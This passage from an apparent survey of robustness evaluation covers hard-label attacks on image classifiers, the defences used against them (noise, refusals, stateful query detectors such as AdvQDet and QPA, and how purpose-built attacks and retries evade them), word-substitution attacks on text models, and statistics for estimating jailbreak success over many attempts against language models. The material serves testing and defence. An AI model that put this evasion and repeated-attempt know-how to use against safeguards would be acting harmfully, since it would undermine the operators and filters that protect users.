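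Noise therefore has little effect on replies for pictures far from a boundary but makes replies near it almost useless. An attack that treats every reply as correct then stalls, and the tester records the model as robust. For this reason, Zimmer and colleagues used PopSkipJump rather than SurFree against noise. PopSkipJump is a version of HopSkipJump built for models whose replies vary.

The CIFAR-10 tests allowed 20,000 queries and an L2 distance of 3. The undefended network had 95% clean accuracy. The last column of the table covers 100 images that this network had classified correctly.

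| Noise added to each value | Clean accuracy | Pictures on which PopSkipJump failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 94% | 53% |
| 0.05 | 82% | 71% |
| 0.07 | 65% | 60% |

More noise isn't always safer. At 0.07, the noise almost stops the attack's search, which adds only about eight misclassifications among the 100 pictures. But the noise by itself should cause about 32, judging by the drop in clean accuracy. Zimmer and colleagues reduced these errors by adding noise only when the network's confidence was low. With noise of 0.05 and a confidence threshold of 0.8, clean accuracy was 94%, and PopSkipJump failed on 59% of pictures.

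On ImageNet, PopSkipJump was too weak to test the noise defence. With an L2 limit of 21 and 40,000 queries, PopSkipJump failed on 97% of pictures for an undefended ResNet-50, while SurFree failed on 61%. Adding noise of 0.05 lowered PopSkipJump's failure rate to 91%, but it also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 81% to 76%, which would cause about six errors in 100 pictures even without an attack.

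### Refusing to answer

Chen and colleagues suggested that a system could refuse to answer when confidence is low, instead of adding noise. Two labels tie at the boundary, so neither can have a confidence above ½, and refusing to answer below a threshold of, say, 0.6 would hide the whole boundary.

An attack designed for only correct and incorrect classifications must also handle refusals. If it counts a refusal as a correct classification, it treats the far edge of the refused region as the boundary and reports too large a distance. If it stops at a refusal, it reports a failure. In either case, the tester learns little about how close the nearest confident error is. Such errors do occur, as when a model confidently classified an altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

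Refusals also make robust accuracy ambiguous. Suppose that under attack a model labels 300 of 1,000 pictures correctly, mislabels 200 and refuses the other 500. Its robust accuracy is 30% if refusals count as failures and 80% if they count as safe. Counting them as safe may suit a content filter that passes refused pictures to a human reviewer. A paper that does so also needs to report how often the system refuses harmless pictures, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%.

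### Detecting similar queries

Most hard-label attacks send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed looking for this pattern instead of judging each picture separately. It argued that defences against attackers who have the model's weights had been hard to find, but that a service that stores past queries has an advantage over one that doesn't.

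*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of a stateful detector: a way of summarising each image, a store of past summaries and a threshold for how similar two summaries may be. Some detectors compare short codes computed from the pixels, and others compare summaries produced by a neural network. According to *Blacklight* (2020), the first stateful detector worked only on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, and it caught only a small share of an attack's queries because it cleared its memory after every detection. The later Blacklight detector reduced the success rate of some attacks to 0%.

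A detector can reject the attacker's query, which cuts off feedback, or return a misleading answer. AdvQDet, a recent detector, returns the label it gave to the most similar earlier picture, so the attacker sees no change even if the model would have misclassified the new one. An attack that treats these labels as the model's real output soon stops getting useful information, and a test based on it will show close to perfect robustness.

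OARS, an adaptive attack that had defeated earlier detectors, reportedly had a 0% success rate against AdvQDet and two other recent detectors, GWAD and QPA. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three again in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. OARS again scored 0% against AdvQDet, but other attacks did much better, including one the team designed for these detectors. The table shows some of their results, with success rates cumulative over runs. A run is one complete attempt on a picture.

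| Detector | Attack | L∞ limit | Runs | Attack success rate | Queries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | standard Square Attack | 0.01 | 1 | 63.8% | 8.7% |
| GWAD | standard Square Attack | 0.05 | 1 | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| QPA | standard Square Attack | 0.05 | 1 | 32.5% | 98.1% |
| QPA | purpose-built attack | 0.05 | 5 | 54.5% | 3.5% |
| AdvQDet | purpose-built attack | 0.05 | 1 | 21.0% | 40.6% |
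| AdvQDet | purpose-built attack | 0.05 | 10 | 39.0% | 54.7% |
| AdvQDet with random cropping | purpose-built attack | 0.05 | 10 | 21.5% | 69.0% |

Ali and colleagues propose that every evaluation of such a detector should measure its false alarm rate, test it under an L∞ limit, repeat the attack with fresh random starts, use several realistic perturbation limits and include an attack designed to avoid detection. The results for QPA show why the norm matters. Its designers had tested it mainly under L2, where the Square Attack succeeded on 1.0% of pictures, but the standard version of the same attack succeeded on 32.5% under L∞. GWAD failed by its designers' own standard as well, since 63.7% of the altered pictures in the first row also met their L2 limit.

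An attacker who fails once can realistically try again after the service has deleted its query records, since no service can store every query for ever. QPA clears its records every 24 hours. The AdvQDet paper estimates that storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes, but doesn't discuss how often the store would need pruning. Against AdvQDet, nine further runs raised the success rate from 21.0% to 39.0%. It reached 75.5% after 22 runs, but the researchers had also raised the limit from 0.05 to 0.09, so the extra runs explain only part of that increase.

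The last column of the table shows that attacks can succeed even when most of their queries are detected. QPA detected 98.1% of the standard Square Attack's queries, yet the attack still succeeded on nearly a third of the pictures. In these tests, the attacker lost only the reply to each detected query. On a service that closes accounts, each detection would count as a flagged query in the cost formula. The purpose-built attack allowed up to 700 queries per run, so AdvQDet's 40.6% detection rate means up to 284 detections in a single run. A service that banned accounts after a handful of detections would be much safer than the attack's 21.0% success rate suggests.

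Ali and colleagues also let the attacker see the model's scores and left hard-label tests for later work. Their results disprove the claims of complete robustness to query-based attacks in general, but an attacker who sees only labels might well succeed less often. When they added random cropping to AdvQDet as a second defence, the attack's success rate was lower at every stage, by 26.5 percentage points in the final comparison. With more queries and different settings, the success rate of a single run against the combined defences rose from 11% to 17%.

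Strict detection can cause false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that comparing queries one pair at a time can produce them, because harmless pictures sometimes look alike. Its method, QPA, judges groups of related queries instead. AdvQDet compares individual pictures, and its designers had not reported a false-alarm rate. Ali and colleagues tested it on a set of German traffic signs. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, it raised a false alarm for 90.7% of the 30 km/h signs and 16.4% of the stop signs. Each false alarm can give an honest user the label of someone else's picture. Raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the rates to 31.8% and 0.5%, but the rate for 80 km/h signs was still 72.6%.

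## How the distance metric and perturbation size change the figure

The QPA detector stopped the Square Attack almost completely under an L2 limit, but not under an L∞ limit. The norm and the limit on perturbation size together determine which altered images a test counts as adversarial examples, and the limits usually used with different norms allow very different changes.

### Converting between norms

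If no value in a picture moves by more than ε, the L2 length of the change is at most ε√*d*, where *d* is the number of values. This is because the length is the square root of a sum of *d* squares, each no larger than ε². In the other direction, no single value can move further than the length of the whole change. For any change *v*:

$$\|v\|_\infty \;\le\; \|v\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|v\|_\infty$$

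By similar reasoning, the L1 size is at most ε*d*. The table applies these rules to AutoAttack's reference limits, which Scionis and colleagues also use.

| | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet at 224 × 224 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual L∞ limit | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Largest L2 change within that L∞ limit | 1.74 | 6.1 |
| Usual L2 limit | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Largest L1 change within that L∞ limit | 96 | 2,361 |
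| Usual L1 limit | 12 | 40 |

On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5, a change that uses the whole L∞ limit has an L2 norm about 3.5 times the L2 limit. If each changed value moves by 8/255, the L2 limit allows about 254 of the 3,072 values to change. But the L2 limit is looser when an attacker concentrates the change, since a single value can move by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit.

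Robustness in one norm guarantees little in another. A CIFAR-10 model that resists every L∞ change up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist only L2 changes up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit of 0.5. A model that resists every L2 change up to that limit is guaranteed to resist only L∞ changes up to about 2.3/255.

The next table shows robust accuracy for some of the models Scionis and colleagues tested, at the usual limits and under their largest set of attacks. C and I are the paper's labels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models.

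| Model | Norm used in adversarial training | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C10 (ResNet-18) | L∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| C11 (ResNet-18) | L2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| C8 | L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| C16 | L0 | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| I1 | L∞ | 8.1% | 4.8% | 45.3% |

C10 and C11 have the same architecture and come from the same defence paper. C10 leads by 13 percentage points under L∞, and C11 leads by 39 under L1. C10 has almost no protection against changes concentrated in a few values, but a paper that reported only L∞ results would make it look like the better defence. C16 ranks first of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under L0, the norm it was built for, but looks worthless in all three columns.

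Which limit is the harder test depends on the model. The usual L2 limit is easier than the L∞ limit for C10 but far harder for I1, which is about 45% robust under the L∞ limit and about 5% robust under the L2 limit.

### Robust accuracy as a curve

Within one norm, the choice of ε matters too. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every ε. If *d*ᵢ is the smallest distance at which an attack fools the model on image *i*, with zero for images that the model already gets wrong, the curve is:

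$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}}{N}$$

The curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at clean accuracy and never rises as ε grows. Two models' curves can cross, so that neither model is more robust at every ε. For example, take the five distances used earlier, 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030, and a second model with distances of 0, 0.006, 0.008, 0.009 and 0.009. At an ε of 0.007, the first model has 40% robust accuracy and the second has 60%. At 0.020, the first still has 20% and the second has 0%.

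Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of published defences can change with the perturbation limit. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, a model labelled C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy at the usual limit of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for C9, but C9 is ahead at larger limits. Under L∞ on ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by almost nine percentage points at 4/255, but I1 overtakes it at larger limits.

The ranking of defences by robust accuracy under AutoAttack changes with ε. Across ten values of ε, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two under L∞.

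These shifts are large, but some may matter little in practice. At a very small ε, the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy. At a very large ε, each model still classifies few images correctly, so a handful of images can decide the order. Ranks are also unstable when the gaps between models are small. At 4/255, the top three ImageNet models have robust accuracies of 54.1%, 54.0% and 53.1%, each measured on 1,000 images. A model may also move many places over the whole range of ε but few between the limits that a particular user cares about.

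### Measuring the whole curve

A paper that tests a few limits gives a few points on the curve. Djilani and colleagues, for example, repeated some of their tests at 8/255 and 16/255. A minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest successful change to each image, estimates the entire curve in one run.

Scionis and colleagues assembled seven attacks of this kind, all of which use gradients. One is their adaptation of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD. When the altered picture fools the model, it shrinks the limit towards the smallest successful change found so far, and otherwise it expands the limit. Each attack can run for up to 500 steps, which the paper counts as 1,000 queries because it counts backward passes as well. The pool also includes versions that start from five random points or aim at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels.

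For each image, the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool gives a point on what they call the attack frontier. The attack optimality index (AOI) measures how close an individual attack *a* comes to this frontier:

$$\text{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \text{area}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here ε_min is the perturbation limit at which the frontier reaches zero robust accuracy, and each area is measured under a robustness curve from 0 to ε_min. If an attack found no adversarial examples, its curve would stay flat at clean accuracy, giving an area of ρ(0) × ε_min and an AOI of 0. An attack that matched the whole pool would have an AOI of 1.

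Suppose a model's frontier consists of the five distances 0, 0.002, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030, and a weaker attack finds 0, 0.003, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.040. Clean accuracy is 80% and ε_min is 0.030, so the flat curve has an area of 0.024. The frontier's area is 0.0092 and the attack's is 0.0098, which gives an AOI of 0.0142/0.0148, or 96%. Yet at an ε of 0.0025, robust accuracy is 80% under the attack and 60% on the frontier. AOI can therefore be high even when the error at one limit is large, although using only five images makes the error look larger than it usually would.

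No single attack was best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues built ensembles. Their procedure starts with no attacks and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average AOI most per extra query. They stopped it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image to get three ensembles, each extending the one before. Under L∞, 2,400 of the smallest ensemble's 4,000 queries go to the adapted Auto-PGD with the score-ratio loss.

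They chose the ensembles using 17 of their 30 defences and tested them on the other 13. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13.

| Norm | Average AOI of the ensemble | Models where its AOI matched or beat AutoAttack's | Models where its robust accuracy at the usual limit was as low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 98.94% | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 99.56% | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 99.57% | 10 | 5 |

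The ensembles did best in L2, where they left an average of 1.5 points less robust accuracy than AutoAttack. In L∞, which most published tests use, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at its own reference limit, by an average of 0.2 points. On one ImageNet model, the ensemble had an AOI of 99.4% but left 33.1% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 32.2% for AutoAttack.

The AOI comparison may slightly disadvantage AutoAttack. AutoAttack doesn't return the smallest perturbation that fools the model, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation limits per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

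Query counts are harder to compare. To test a single perturbation limit, AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries on the 13 models, depending on the model and norm. The ensembles have a fixed maximum number of queries and return the whole curve across perturbation sizes.

### Ranking defences without choosing ε

The second index, the defence optimality index (DOI), compares a model with the best result that any model in the set achieved on each image. Scionis and colleagues take the largest of the models' distances for every image and call the resulting curve the defence frontier:

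$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\text{area}_f}{\text{area}_{\text{defence frontier}}}$$

The area under a complete robustness curve equals the average distance, because an image at distance *d*ᵢ adds 1/*N* to the curve's height from 0 up to *d*ᵢ. The DOI is therefore a model's average distance divided by that of a hypothetical model with the best result on every image. The areas for the two five-image models above are 0.0092 and 0.0064, so the DOI would rank the first model higher even though the second has the higher curve at 0.007.

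The same thing happens with real models. I3 has the highest robust accuracy of the ten ImageNet models at an L∞ limit of 4/255, but its DOI of 75.0% is only the fourth highest, behind I9, I10 and I4. C19 leads C9 by more than 11 points at an L2 limit of 0.5, but C9 has a slightly higher DOI (60.4% against 59.5%).

A DOI ranking removes the choice of ε by giving every ε equal weight, up to the largest distance in the set. An operator who expects only changes too small to notice gains nothing from a model's robustness to much larger ones, but that robustness still improves the model's DOI. Robust accuracy at one well-chosen ε would be more useful to this operator. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area doesn't show where on the curve a model is robust, and advise users to consider which part matters to them.

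Both indices also depend on the pool. If a new defence raised the defence frontier's area by 10%, the DOI of the top L∞ model on CIFAR-10 would fall from 87.7% to 79.7% without any change to that model. The order of the existing models would stay the same, since they all share the denominator. Scionis and colleagues released a fixed pool for this reason. Similarly, an AOI of 100% means only that no attack in the pool did better.

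The gradient-based pool is a more serious limitation for defences that mask their gradients. All seven attacks could miss the same adversarial examples. The frontier would then be too high, the ensembles would score close to 100% and the defence would get an undeserved DOI. Scionis and colleagues say that their tests don't faithfully evaluate such defences. Hard-label attacks could be added to the pool because the method needs only a distance for each image, but label requests and gradient steps would have to be counted consistently.

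The limits of the pool also affect a shortcut they propose. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, a tester can reject the new one immediately, because further queries can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the 12,000-query ensemble is the final standard, but a stronger attack could still lower the established defence's curve below the new one's.

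### Mean distance and success within ε

Hard-label papers mainly report either the average distance an attack has reached after *Q* queries or the share of images on which it got within ε. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, report average distance. Their attack starts from a picture the model already gets wrong and always ends its binary search on the wrong-label side, so they describe its success rate as always 100%. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) makes the same point about the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which leaves only distance and queries to compare.

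The two measures can rank attacks in opposite orders. Suppose attacks A and B each spend 1,000 queries on the same five ImageNet pictures and reach these L2 distances:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Distances | 1.0, 2.0, 2.5, 2.8, 30.0 | 3.2, 3.5, 4.0, 4.3, 5.0 |
| Mean | 7.66 | 4.00 |
| Median | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Success within 3.0 | 80% | 0% |
| Success within 12.3 | 80% | 100% |

B's mean distance is little more than half of A's, but B fails on every picture at the usual limit of 3.0. A tester who chose B for its lower mean would report 100% robust accuracy on these five pictures, although A's successes show that the true figure is at most 20%. A has the lower median, but that median would be the same whether A's last distance were 3 or 300. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, likewise warns that a median doesn't fully describe the average change an attack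 needs.

The limit of 12.3 comes from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), which reports both measures and sets ε to √(0.001*d) for L2 attacks on ImageNet. At 224 × 224 pixels, this limit is about four times the usual 3.0 and is equivalent to changing every value by about 8/255. A reader who takes an attack success rate at 12.3 as a result for 3.0 will therefore underestimate the model's robustness.

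A published mean distance isn't enough to work out the share of pictures for which an attack succeeds within a given limit. In that paper's tests on a vision transformer, HopSkipJump reached a mean distance of 9.0 after 5,000 untargeted queries. Since distances can't be negative, at most 74% of the pictures can be at 12.3 or further, so at least 26% must be within that limit. With a limit of 3.0, the share could be zero.

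The number of queries also changes which attack has the lower mean. On the same transformer, HopSkipJump had a lower mean than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (19.4 versus 25.3) but a higher one after 10,000 (5.6 versus 4.6). In one of Ma and colleagues' untargeted CIFAR-10 tests, the Boundary Attack had a lower mean than Sign-OPT after 1,000 queries (2.7 versus 4.2) but a higher one after 10,000 (1.1 versus 0.25).

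Both measures come from the same data. If *S*(ε, *Q*) is the share of images within ε after *Q* queries, then:

$$\text{mean distance after } Q = \int_0^\infty \bigl(1 - S(\varepsilon, Q)\bigr)\,d\varepsilon$$

If a paper publishes the distance for every image at several query counts, readers can calculate both the mean distance and the success rate at any perturbation limit. They can't recover the success rate from the mean alone, because the mean combines the results at all limits. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021) plots success rate and L2 distance separately against the number of queries, including those each attack used to find its starting point.

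Even per-image distances can be misleading if the attack stopped early. Liu and colleagues' DPAttack stops once it gets within ε or runs out of queries. With a limit of 0.05, it may record 0.049 for an image that it could have made the model misclassify at 0.010. Stopping early doesn't affect the success rate at 0.05, but a mean or a curve computed from these distances would overstate robustness at smaller limits.

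Some papers average the distance over successful attacks only. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) does this because a failed attack has no meaningful distance, and it also reports the success rate. Reported alone, the average favours attacks that fail on difficult images. Attack A's mean distance over its successes within 3.0 is about 2.1, but it would be 1.0 if A had succeeded only on the first picture.

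*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) defines success differently. The attack starts from a picture of the target class and succeeds when it has reduced that picture's distance from the original by a set percentage. If the two pictures start 100 apart and the required reduction is 50%, a picture at a distance of 50 counts as a success. This measures how quickly the search progresses, but it is a poor measure of how robust the model is at any ordinary perturbation limit.

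*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses robust accuracy for L∞ and median distance for the other norms. It sets a separate L∞ limit ε for each model so that the best attack leaves roughly 50% accuracy. This is sensible for comparing attacks, since an ε at which they all succeed or all fail would show no difference between them. But the accuracies can't be used to compare models, because a weak model at a small ε and a strong one at a large ε will both score about 50%.

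### Measuring changes to text

Text has no equivalent of moving every brightness value by 4/255. Hard-label attacks on text classifiers usually replace words with synonyms until the label changes, then try to make the altered text closer to the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, measure the result in four ways:

- the share of words changed;
- semantic similarity, which is the cosine similarity between numerical summaries of the two texts from a sentence encoder;
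- the increase in grammatical errors;
- perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the altered text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2.

LBA first swaps random words for synonyms until the classifier errs, then restores as many of the original words as it can. Next, it repeatedly proposes a new synonym for one of the changed words. Before querying the classifier, it scores each proposal by the four measures and by how often changes at that position have flipped the label so far. It usually skips proposals that score badly.

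The table shows results for five hard-label attacks on BERT, a widely used language model. In these tests, BERT classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The reviews averaged 152 words, and each attack had 200 queries per review.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 97.1% | 34.2% | 0.692 | 439 |
| HQA-Attack | 97.1% | 23.7% | 0.794 | 284 |
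| LeapAttack | 97.1% | 23.0% | 0.799 | 282 |
| TextHoaxer | 97.1% | 17.2% | 0.858 | 199 |
| LBA | 97.1% | 8.2% | 0.926 | 105 |

All five attacks have the same success rate because they find the first altered text in the same way and have no distance limit. As with mean distance for images, the attacks differ only in the other columns. If a success had to leave at least 90% of the words unchanged, the five rates would probably be very different, but the averages aren't enough to calculate them.

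Averaging perturbation size over only the successful attacks can also mislead. On long film reviews from IMDB, the score-based attack TextFooler changed an average of 3.1% of words and LBA changed 4.2%, but TextFooler succeeded on 40.3% of texts and LBA on 87.3%. TextFooler's average may be lower simply because it covers easier texts. Guo and colleagues therefore excluded attacks from the quality comparison if their success rate was more than 20 percentage points below the others.

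### When the meaning changes

Replacing words in a text can change its correct label. Changing "a good film" to "a bad film" replaces one word in three, and a classifier that switches from positive to negative is correct. If a test's similarity rule is loose enough to allow such changes, the test counts correct answers as successful attacks and understates robustness.

Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label altered film reviews. The volunteers saw 50 texts for each attack and dataset. On MR, a set of short reviews, they gave LBA's texts the original label 70.4% of the time, the highest rate of the five attacks. On IMDB, the rate was 90.6% for LBA and 64.4% for HLA.

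These rates can be used to roughly correct the attacks' success rates. On IMDB, all five attacks had a success rate of 88.8% with the query budget used for this check. If we count only texts whose label the volunteers judged unchanged, the rate falls to about 80% for LBA and 57% for HLA. On MR, the same correction lowers LBA's success rate from 93.6% to about 66%, so the share of correctly classified reviews that survive the attack rises from about 6% to 34%.

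The correction is probably too large. Guo and colleagues don't report how often the volunteers agreed with the labels of the unaltered reviews, and people may disagree about a short, ambiguous review even when it is unaltered. GPT-4o, which they also used as a judge, gave the expected label to only 91.5% of the original MR reviews and to 66.2% of the versions LBA altered with a smaller query budget. The drop of about 25 points is a better guide to the effect of the changes, though GPT-4o can also misread a text whose meaning is intact. A GPT-4o model was one of the paper's targets, and LBA fooled it on 71.7% of MR reviews.

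A stricter similarity threshold would exclude some of the texts whose meaning changed, but texts with the same similarity score keep their original label more often on some datasets than on others. LBA's altered texts had an average similarity of 0.85 on both MR and AG, a set of news items sorted by topic. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of the altered MR texts and 87.4% of the altered AG texts. Changing one word can reverse the verdict of a 20-word review, while a news item about sport usually contains several other words that indicate its topic.

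An altered text can keep its label and still be hard to read. GPT-4o rated only 15.5% of LBA's altered news items as fully understandable, the highest rate of the five attacks. Requiring readable text would therefore reduce the number of successful attacks and raise measured robustness. For a spam filter, that requirement would make sense if the message has to persuade a reader, but not if the sender only needs someone to click a link.

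## Attack attempts against language models

Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, such as a request for help with something harmful. The attacker has no original text to stay close to, so the prompt can have any length and style as long as the reply is useful to the attacker. An altered film review, by contrast, has to keep the original's meaning so that the original's label is still correct.

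*AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a set of tools for testing language models, points out that attackers usually control nearly the whole prompt, so limiting its distance from an original input is of little use. The main limit is instead the attacker's effort, measured in attempts, queries, computation or time.

An image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label every time, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt it refuses once may work on the next try. There is also no correct label to compare the reply with, so a judge, either a person or, often, another language model, has to decide whether the reply counts as harmful.

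### Success within N attempts

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat an attempt as one run of the whole process, in which the attack produces a prompt, the model replies and the judge gives a verdict. The attack success rate at *N* attempts, or ASR@*N*, is the expected share of harmful requests for which at least one of *N* attempts succeeds. If there are *K* requests, and each attempt at request *i* succeeds independently with probability *p*ᵢ, then:

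$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

ASR@1 is the average of the probabilities, but ASR@*N* also depends on how they vary across requests. Suppose attacks on System A and System B both succeed on 1% of single attempts. In System A, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so ASR@100 is 63%. In System B, 1% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, so ASR@100 is still 1%.

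A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish System A from System B. An attacker with one particular request in mind would probably get an answer from System A by trying repeatedly, but more attempts never help on System B. System B's developer also has a short list of requests to fix.

### Predicting many attempts from few

Most real systems probably fall between these extremes. Feng and colleagues assume that the probabilities follow a Beta distribution, whose shape between 0 and 1 is set by two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β). A small α means many requests have a probability close to zero.

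The table adds two such systems to the example. All four have an ASR@1 of 1%.

| How the risk is spread | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 1% chance (System A) | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| Beta, α = 1 and β = 99 | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 and β = 9.9 | 7.0% | 21.7% | 37.3% |
| 1% of requests always succeed (System B) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

To estimate α and β, a tester makes *n* attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the values that make those counts most likely. For large *N*, the model then gives:

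$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Making ten times as many attempts divides the share of unbroken requests by 10^α, which is 10 when α is 1 but only 1.26 when α is 0.1. Under the paper's formula, risk therefore grows slowly with *N* when α is small, although the paper says at one point that it grows rapidly.

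The approximation is also accurate only when *N* is large compared with β. With α = 1 and β = 99, it gives an ASR@100 of 1% instead of 50.3%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction that replaces *N* with *N* + β + (α − 1)/2 and gives the right answer here. They mostly omit it for simplicity, because it makes a negligible difference at the large *N* they focus on. They also describe β values below 2 as common, although only four of their 12 fits had a β that low. The correction is likely to matter more for models that attacks rarely break, since a low average success probability tends to go with a high β.

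Their preferred estimate starts from the success rate already measured at *n* attempts:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 75% of requests have been broken within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, ten times as many attempts should reduce the unbroken share from 25% to about 10.7%. The predicted ASR@1,000 is therefore 89.3%.

Feng and colleagues tested this with three attacks, two target models and two judges, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 of those attempts. The table shows the results for one target, GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own judge. The simple method treats each request's observed success rate as its true probability of success.

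| Attack | Fitted α | Measured ASR@1,000 | Beta prediction | Simple prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.16 | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Text Augmentation | 0.37 | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.99 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

Across all 12 combinations, the Beta prediction was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simple one by 12.04. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the Beta prediction, which doesn't match its table of results.) The simple method does badly because it assumes that if the first 100 attempts at a request fail, all later attempts will too. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but less than a 1% chance that 1,000 do.

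The Beta prediction of the attack success rate was too low in nine of the 12 cases, so it usually overstated safety. The worst case was Text Augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini with the other judge, where the prediction was 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%. This six-point error is large relative to the share of requests on which the attack failed, which was 11.4% rather than the predicted 17.5%.

The best attack can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted parameters imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for Text Augmentation. Text Augmentation was ahead by the 15th attempt and led by more than 17 percentage points after 1,000. A paper that reported only single-attempt results would therefore have ranked ADV-LLM first, even though Text Augmentation is the stronger attack for anyone willing to try 15 times.

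Testers with a limited total number of attempts also have to choose between testing more requests and making more attempts at each. With about 8,000 attempts, the choice made little difference. The average error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 attempts each, and 2.27 for 40 requests with 200 each. With about 800 attempts, the average error was lower for 80 requests with ten attempts each (2.98) than for 159 with five (3.42) or 40 with 20 (3.46).

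### Budget@τ

The same model can estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate τ. Feng and colleagues call this number Budget@τ:

$$N_\tau \approx n\left(\frac{1-\text{ASR@}n}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

One proposal is to report Budget@90% because it is easy to interpret and reflects how quickly the risk grows. In three tests with a target of 95%, the budgets predicted from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true budgets were 484, 320 and 223.

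These were easy tests, since all three true budgets were less than two and a half times the number of attempts already made. The prediction of 197 involved no extrapolation. Longer extrapolations are very sensitive to α because it appears in the exponent as 1/α. For example, ADV-LLM had broken 75.2% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini after 1,000 attempts. Reaching 95% would take about 22 million attempts per request with the fitted α of 0.16, but only about 3 million if α were 0.20.

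### Where the model can fail

A Beta distribution gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so the model predicts that every request will eventually succeed. This prediction can be very wrong, as it is for System B. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so ASR@*N* levels off at 1 − π. However, π is difficult to estimate from few attempts, because even 100 failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability of up to 3% per attempt.

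Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that this matters in practice. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. A Beta distribution chosen to match the first two figures predicts about 85% at 100 attempts. The observed rate may be lower because some scenarios were nearly unbreakable for these attacks. This check is rough because a proper fit would use the counts for each scenario, and the attempts may not have been independent.

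The Beta distribution passed Feng and colleagues' statistical tests in nine of 12 cases. The other three were borderline or had unusually many requests that almost never or almost always succeeded. The prediction errors in these three cases were 0.5, 2.3 and 6.1 points, so a poor fit doesn't always lead to a poor prediction.

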